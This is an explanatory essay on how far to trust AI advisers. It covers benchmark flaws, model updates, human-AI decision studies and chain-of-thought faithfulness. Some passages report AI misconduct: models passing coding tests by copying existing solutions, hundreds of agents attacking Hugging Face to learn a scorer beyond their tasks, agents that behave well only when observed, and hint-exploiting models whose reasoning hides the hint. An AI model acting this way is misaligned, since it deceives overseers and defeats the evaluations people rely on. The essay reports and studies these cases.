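The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to the reviewers as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. But for someone using the models tested, a score of 60% did not mean that 60% of the changes would be usable.

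### When the model changes

Companies often update an AI system without changing how it looks to the user. The new version may be better, but most of the system's track record comes from the old version. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in Epoch's October tests. If Epoch used comparable tasks and grading in November, the update to Claude Fable 5.2 added 17 points and the update to GPT-6.2 Astra added none, a difference nobody could have predicted from the October scores.

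Old records can also make AI look worse than it is. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed this in 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later managed it in 15.8%.

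The software around a model also affects its performance. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with its own program, which lets models read files and execute commands. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded this program and raised the limits on how much text they could use. A manager should therefore treat new tools or instructions as an update, even if the underlying model is the same.

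She can still use the old record. One method, which statisticians call a power prior, counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version was right in 95 of 100 cases and the new version has been right in 28 of 30. If she counts each old case as a fifth of a new one, the old record becomes 19 right out of 20, and the combined record is 47 out of 50.

| Weight on each old case | Combined record | 95% range for the new version's accuracy |
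|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 of 130 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 47 of 50 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| 0 | 28 of 30 | 0.79 to 0.98 |

When the two records agree, as they do here, the discount mostly affects how sure she can be, but when they disagree it can change the estimate a lot. If the new version had been right in only 22 of 30 cases, giving the old record full weight would put the combined accuracy at 90%, a weight of 0.2 would put it at 82%, and no weight would put it at 73%. A system that was still 95% accurate would do that badly less than one time in 1,000, so she should drop the old record and use the 73%.

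She has to judge how much the update changed to decide how far to discount the old record, and running both versions on the same past cases gives her some evidence. If their yes-or-no answers differ in only 4 of 100 cases, their accuracy on those cases can't differ by more than 4 points. The old version got 95 right, so the new one got between 91 and 99 right, and she could give the old record nearly full weight. If the answers differ in 30 cases, the update was large and the old record is worth little. The comparison is fair only if the new version didn't learn the outcomes of those cases in training.

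### When only some of the results count

Suppose 20 vendors each offer a system that is right 90% of the time. A manager tests each system on 100 cases and buys the one with the highest score. That score will typically be about 95%, because the system that comes first among 20 equals was lucky on the test. The next year its accuracy drops to about 90%, although the system hasn't changed. To find out how accurate it is, she has to test it again on new cases.

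Public leaderboards have the same problem when many systems compete. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster objects that new AI systems are scored every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human mark by chance. Luck is a weaker explanation when several systems reach the mark at about the same time, as they did in July 2026.

Following the advice can also leave some outcomes unknown. Suppose the system assesses 200 possible new products and recommends 100. The shop stocks only those, and 90 sell well, so the system's record is 90 right out of 100. But the shop doesn't know how many of the 100 rejected products would have sold, so the system's accuracy over all 200 could be anything from 45% to 95%. The manager could narrow this range by stocking a few of the rejected products, chosen at random.

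Selection can also make a record look too bad. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks are more useful for comparing models, but the average score on them understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### When the score stops measuring the skill

SWE-bench Verified shows how a good test can lose its value. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems for unfair tests, and AI companies soon quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

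First, many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. These were the hardest problems, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 alone make up 16% of its 500 problems. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

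The second reason is that the models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public projects whose code AI companies use for training. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it drew on notes from a later version of the software. Those notes mentioned a feature that the tests required but the problem description left out.

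The two flaws together make scores less reliable than either would alone. If 16% of the problems are nearly impossible to solve without having seen the answers, scores should level off around 84%, and the best model had reached 80.9%. Above 84%, a model can improve mainly by remembering answers, so a higher score may mean it saw more of the test in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, which found that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least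 a third of the broken ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied existing solutions from the projects' files instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A user whose problem nobody has solved yet can't expect such a model to succeed as often as it did on the test.

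AI agents went much further during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. They attacked even though they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. A broken task therefore does more than add noise to a record, because if cheating is the only way to pass it, a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

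Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should trust a leaderboard that doesn't publish an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. A buyer could learn a lot from the second score alone. If a model does much worse on the problems that passed the audit, flaws in the other problems inflated its headline score.

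### Good behavior under observation

A track record can be long, accurate and free of cheating, yet still leave out the situation that matters most. Suppose the manager wants to let an AI agent handle the shop's orders and payments. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is reliable everywhere, a 5% chance that it fails in 1% of cases whether or not anyone is watching, and a 5% chance that it is reliable only when it believes someone is watching. She then observes the agent at work.

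| Possibility | Before | After 300 clean cases | After 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable everywhere | 90% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Fails in 1% of cases | 5% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| Reliable only when it believes it is observed | 5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The observations almost rule out ordinary unreliability. But they can't distinguish an agent that is reliable everywhere from one that behaves well only when observed, because both would produce a clean record. The probability that the agent behaves well only when observed even rises slightly, because ordinary unreliability has been nearly ruled out, and a million more observed cases would not lower it.

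She needs cases in which the agent doesn't know that she will check, such as real orders that she picks at random and reviews afterward. The more of these the agent recognizes as tests, the less she learns from them. If it recognizes 90% of her tests, only 30 of 300 clean results show how it behaves when it doesn't expect a check. By the rule of three, those 30 bound its failure rate at 10%, whereas all 300 would have bounded it at 1%.

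How much to worry that a system will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere depends on the system. A forecasting program that turns sales figures into a number has no information about who is watching. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned about how the test would be scored. They wrongly believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers, and METR found that much of what they did was a response to this belief. The incident shows that an agent's beliefs about how it will be checked can affect what it does, but it doesn't show how often agents behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

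### Public forecasting records

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. Their questions are about future events, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, and the organizers publish the scores. These scores are among the best public records of any AI adviser, but people still disagree about what they prove.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench results and the latest Metaculus contest, in which the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters. The change was fast. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four earlier Metaculus contests between professionals and the best bots:

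| Contest | Professionals' lead over the bots | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |

If the scores in these four results are comparable with those of 2026, the professionals lost nearly all of their lead within about a year, even though in the summer of 2025 the results suggested that it was growing. Estimates made in the meantime varied. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, estimated that the top professionals were still somewhat ahead and that AI systems would catch up in about six months. It also quoted several people in the field who thought this underestimated the AI systems.

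ForecastBench's results are harder to interpret because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment objects that the claim that AI has matched superforecasters rests on a preliminary leaderboard. On another ForecastBench leaderboard, the superforecasters still ranked first, and on market questions they scored 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the closest AI.

That lead may be less solid than it looks. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, the superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 resolved questions. The overall score gives these the same total weight as 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. The analysis also reproduces a published market score of 75.6 for the superforecasters, not 80.3. Their forecasts date from 2024 and can't have changed, so the difference must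 come from which questions had been resolved or how the organizers adjusted for difficulty.

By the same formula, a program that copied the market price would score about 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6, so their squared error was lower than the market's by 0.0173 per question, or about 1 in total over all 57 questions. A single forecast of 0% for an event that then happened would add as much squared error. The human score that AI systems have to beat is itself an estimate from a short record.

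*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming a clear win for AI often test models on questions whose answers were already known. A model tested this way may have learned the outcome in training or found it in a news article it retrieved during the test.

The kind of question also matters. Some of the superforecasters Good Judgment surveyed objected that many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI systems benefit more from quick access to data than from good judgment. This objection hardly applies to the shop manager, because predicting heater sales is largely a matter of using data well. But neither leaderboard includes questions about a particular shop's heater sales. A high rank is a good reason for her to try a system, but she still has to score its forecasts of her own sales.

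## When does the AI alone decide better than a person it advises?

Suppose the manager has scored the system's forecasts of her own sales for two years, and they have clearly been more accurate than hers. Its advice will probably improve her orders, but she might do better still by letting the system decide what to order. To find out, she would need to measure three results on the same task: hers alone, the system's alone, and hers with the system's advice.

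### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that included all three measurements. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75, g is 0.5.

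Across 370 such results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so on average there was no synergy. The size and direction of the second result depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments in which | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The human was better alone | +0.46 |
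| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one experiment they cite, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

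Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people's general habit of moving too little toward advice could produce the same pattern. Suppose the manager always gives the AI a weight of 0.39, the laboratory average, and that their errors are independent. If her typical error is 5 heaters and the AI's is 8, her final error is 4.4, smaller than either of theirs alone. If hers is 8 and the AI's is 5, her final error is 5.3, so she would do better to leave the decision to the AI.

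Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time.

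Only 171 of these results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In this subset the combinations again did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35 and a 95% range of −0.52 to −0.18. That range overlaps the earlier one of −0.39 to −0.07, so the two figures don't show that combinations have become worse. The subset is also small and possibly unusual, since experimenters may be more likely to measure the AI alone when they already expect it to do well.

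The results also vary widely. About 94% of the variation in the subset reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the deficit from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because researchers identify the better party after seeing the scores, and when the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. A manager has to identify the better party in advance, which she can do only if she has a record for both.

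In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched 15,495 records, chose the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and models from different companies tend to share errors. Stronger evidence for the result comes from the 2024 analysis, which was done by hand on almost entirely different studies and found the same pattern.

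In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone. However, the analysis did not correct for its many comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

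### An experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why advice from a better judge might fail to help an expert, using 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. Radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They then gave the probability of each of several abnormalities and said whether to follow up.

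The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, so it lacked the clinical history that the radiologists could use. The researchers scored everyone against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. Some of the radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, most of them at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the predictions changed one person's view of a case. Before starting, all of the radiologists read about the AI's past performance and studied 50 examples of its output.

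The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments did so 88% of the time, which means the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. A person who combined the two well would have been more accurate than the AI.

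The AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but on average brought the radiologists no closer to the specialists' judgment. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

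Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight on the log-odds scale. When a prediction by itself should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by 10, they multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. But underweighting can't explain why advice made some judgments worse, since moving a judgment slightly in the right direction still improves it.

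The harm came from correlation neglect: radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance that it is present, while the AI gives 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as independent becomes more confident that the abnormality is present, because 30% is above the usual 10%. But the AI has examined the same shadow. If it usually gives about 70% when such a shadow is a real abnormality, 30% is evidence against one, and the radiologist should become less confident. The researchers estimate that neglecting the shared evidence led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their judgments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction increased their error.

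The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, if a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. When missing an abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. When a miss costs a great deal, a radiologist should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction, but many more should if radiologists combined it perfectly with their own evidence. This result therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes, which better training might reduce.

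The AI dates from 2019, and it may make sense to give newer systems a larger share of cases. The experiment used specialists' opinion as the right answer rather than a confirmed diagnosis, although the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer. The average doesn't describe everyone, because 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin's finding that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI appears to come from the same experiment, so it is not separate evidence about how radiologists use AI.

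### Assigning cases by the AI's confidence

If advice adds little, the AI could decide the cases it is sure about and leave the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities against known answers.

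In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they were clearly adding something. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had simply copied the AI. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and people decide within it. A second stage tested this rule and several others on new participants:

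| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% |

The last two results are too close to tell apart. Nearly all the gain over the AI alone came from giving people the right cases. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added almost nothing, which makes sense because a probability near 50% contains little information.

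The fact-checkers underused the AI for a different reason from the radiologists. They responded to its probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but were far too confident in what they had found themselves. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, nobody overrules it or spends time on cases it would get right anyway.

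People can add less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time alone. The best rule would still have people decide about 14% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Both of these accuracies are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o, and nobody has run the experiment with Sol. In a check of 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

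The shop could use the same method. The manager would group past forecasts by the system's stated confidence and compare the system's errors with her own in each group. She would then let the system place orders without her in the groups where it does better. With only 24 months of records, the groups would be tiny, so she would have to pool many products or use only two groups.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

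Long before modern AI, psychologists compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas. Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

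These studies mostly compare a person's judgment with a formula's. They don't show what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and may overrule it, which is how most organizations use such tools. Meehl's example of the professor's broken leg shows that overruling the formula can be clearly right. Whether it helps in general depends on how often people do it because of evidence as strong as a broken leg, and how often because of a feeling about the case. The radiology and fact-checking experiments suggest that people often act on such a feeling. Records from real workplaces let researchers check this where people knew their cases well and had something at stake.

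### Which overrides helped?

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the scores but could still hire lower-scoring applicants. An earlier version of the paper reports that testing increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

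Workers hired by managers who overruled the test more often tended to leave sooner. If managers had overruled it mainly because they knew something useful about an applicant, those workers should have stayed longer. But the firms did not assign managers at random, so managers who often overruled the test may have differed in other ways that made workers leave. A manager might also accept a shorter stay for a better worker.

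Judges deciding on bail did little better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. The data cover one US city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

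The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic recent events. The comparison relies on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released, since nobody can observe that.

Human judgment does better in sales forecasting. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analyzed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where employees could adjust a computer's forecast. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more often than upward ones. Employees were also more likely to adjust in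 the wrong direction when they raised a forecast, apparently out of optimism.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because people usually need a reason, such as a canceled promotion or a lost customer, to make a large one. They may make a small one only because they want to take part. The manager who always gives the AI's forecast the same weight makes these small adjustments every month, whether or not she has information the AI lacks.

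The hotel's order for 15 heaters is a good reason to raise the forecast, but employees did worst when they adjusted upward. Before adding all 15, she should check whether the order is firm and how often such orders have fallen through. She should also write down the system's original forecast, her change and her reason for it. After a few dozen overrides, she could compare the system's forecasts and her own with actual sales, separately for large orders, promotions and hunches. She might find that she should keep making one kind of override and stop making the others.

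### A test of whether a person adds information

The manager can also find out, without overriding the AI, whether she knows anything it doesn't. Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test checks whether the human's judgment still predicts outcomes among cases that the algorithm can't tell apart. If it does, the human is using information that the algorithm lacks or doesn't use well.

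Suppose the AI gave 40 products the same 70% chance of meeting their sales targets, and the manager had written down her own answers before seeing this:

| Manager's own prediction | Products | Met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| No | 20 | 11 (55%) |

The AI was well calibrated, since 28 of the 40 products met their targets. But the manager could tell the better prospects from the worse ones. To check whether this was luck, she can shuffle her 40 answers among the products many times and count how often the shuffled answers separate the products as well as her real answers did. The shuffled answers would do that only about 4% of the time.

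The cases have to be ones the AI gave the same probability. If she grouped everything between 60% and 80%, her answers might only separate the cases the AI put at 62% from those it put at 78%. She also has to record her answers before seeing the AI's, or hers will partly repeat them.

Passing this test doesn't mean she should make the decision. In the table, even the products she rejected met their targets more often than not. If any product with a better than even chance is worth stocking, her information doesn't change what she should stock, and if she overruled the AI on the 20 she rejected, she would be wrong about 11 of them. Her information becomes useful if a product needs more than a 65% chance of meeting its target to be worth stocking. She should then stock the 20 she believed in and leave out the rest.

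The radiologists also pass the test. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities of an abnormality to the patients who had one, yet most of them were less accurate than the AI. Alur and colleagues similarly found that emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract used information that a standard risk score left out, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were.

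If a person fails the test over many cases, there is little reason to involve them for the sake of accuracy. If they pass, it may be best to give what they know to the system as an input. For example, the shop's system could treat the manager's "yes" or "no" as another piece of data and produce a chance of 85% or 55%. This uses her information without relying on her to weight it. It works only while she answers honestly, and someone who wants a particular outcome could learn to exaggerate.

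### Reasons to keep a human decision

Some people object that accuracy isn't all that matters. A defendant may be entitled to a decision by somebody who must answer for it and who will listen to arguments the algorithm can't consider. A hospital may want doctors who can still read an X-ray when the software fails. These are good reasons to accept some loss of accuracy, but the loss should be measured. In the prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, having people decide every statement would add 34 errors per 1,000. That increase might be more acceptable in a court than in a stockroom, though the people harmed by a court's errors include defendants whom a judge wrongly detains.

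Leaving a decision to a person also doesn't guarantee the accountability that justifies doing so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. Afterward they returned to their usual practice, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters' attention changed the judges' decisions but didn't make their use of the algorithm more effective.

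A tool's design can also influence decisions that formally belong to a person. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations to an algorithm's risk predictions changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. If a judge's decision depends on whether the screen shows a recommendation, whoever designed the screen shares responsibility for that decision.

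An organization can sometimes preserve responsibility and the right to object without having a person decide every case. It can name somebody who answers for the system's results and let anyone affected by a decision appeal to a person. Appeals may also improve accuracy, because the people who appeal often know something about their case that the AI didn't. Appeals work less well when an error causes harm before anyone can appeal, or when the people affected don't know that they can.

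The evidence that people lose skill when AI does their work is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of their procedures without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and other measures did not clearly decline. More established research on pilots finds that automation leaves their manual skills mostly intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

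The manager can protect her skill without giving up any accuracy. In randomly chosen months, she can make a full forecast of her own before opening the system's, and still order what the system recommends. This takes a few hours. It keeps her in practice for when the system fails, and gives her the unaided forecasts she needs to test whether she still knows something that the system's forecasts don't reflect.

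## Does reading an AI's reasoning reveal its errors?

So far the manager has judged the AI by comparing its answers with outcomes. She could also read its reasoning before she places an order. Suppose she asks a language model for a November forecast, and it answers "140 heaters" with a page explaining that October sales were strong, a rival shop has closed, and the weather service expects a cold month. If these considerations produced the forecast, she can find flaws in the forecast by finding flaws in them. Even if they didn't, the page might give her the information she needs to check the forecast.

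An explanation can show how an answer was reached without showing whether it is right, and vice versa. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, but nobody could tell from reading it whether the prediction is right. If somebody guesses that 8,051 is not a prime number and later discovers that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the multiplication proves the guess right even though it played no part in producing it.

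### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models now write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which these steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in what models do.

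In one common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. They ask again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

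*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested in 2025 how often models that used a hint to answer a question acknowledged it in their reasoning. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

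Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across 10,276 switches, the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size explained almost none of this range, but the kind of hint mattered:

| What the hint said | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
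| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Ordinary questions rarely include an answer key, but they often include someone's opinion or an earlier answer. The manager is therefore most likely to introduce the influences that the AI discloses least. If she mentions that her supplier expects to sell 150 heaters, the AI may move its forecast toward 150 but attribute the forecast to the weather.

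The exact rates are uncertain. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the scoring was more lenient. On the same transcripts, a second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. The test also counts a model as unfaithful if it changed its answer to the hinted one for an unrelated reason.

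Users often see less than the researchers did. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A short answer can't repeat everything in the reasoning, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment. But someone who reads only the answer won't learn what influenced it.

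A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody inserts a hint. One sign is that the model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer yes when the manager asks whether heaters will outsell garden chairs, and yes again when she asks whether chairs will outsell heaters. *Position* (2026) describes a test she could run herself, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning. If the forecast is explained by a cold November, she can ask again with a mild one, and if the answer is still 140, the explanation was wrong.

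Tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful measure slightly different things. Some edit the written steps and check whether the answer changes, while others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so a model that does well on one kind of test may not do as well on the other.

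### The dispute over chains of thought

Researchers disagree about what chains of thought are, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) presents both sides. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares them to mumbling to jog one's memory. In his view, the words help the model retrieve an answer but don't necessarily describe how it does so. His group found that replacing a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't make it worse at a formal reasoning task. In another study, strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought.

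Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's models reason as a person would. He dismisses a well-known set of critical results from Apple as a quirk of models that are now obsolete. Researchers on both sides accept that the newest models produce important and correct results, and that findings from small open models may not apply to them. But a correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasoning produced it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private, so outsiders can't repeat many of these tests on the newest ones.

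Even when some of the written steps affect the answer, it is hard to tell which. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each point in a chain of thought and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model noted a possible mistake in two separate steps. The first step changed nothing, while the second increased the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. For one model, only about 2% of steps had a clear effect.

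Du and colleagues then trained AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Of the steps that the better judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% actually mattered when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% did when it was right. The study didn't test people, and human experts might do better.

Given this evidence, the manager learns more from finding a mistake in the model's chain of thought than from finding none. If she reads that the model counted a festival's one-time purchase as ordinary demand, she has good reason to doubt its forecast of 140. Even if she finds no mistake, something the text leaves out may have shaped the forecast.

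### Do explanations help readers catch wrong answers?

Early experiments on this question were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

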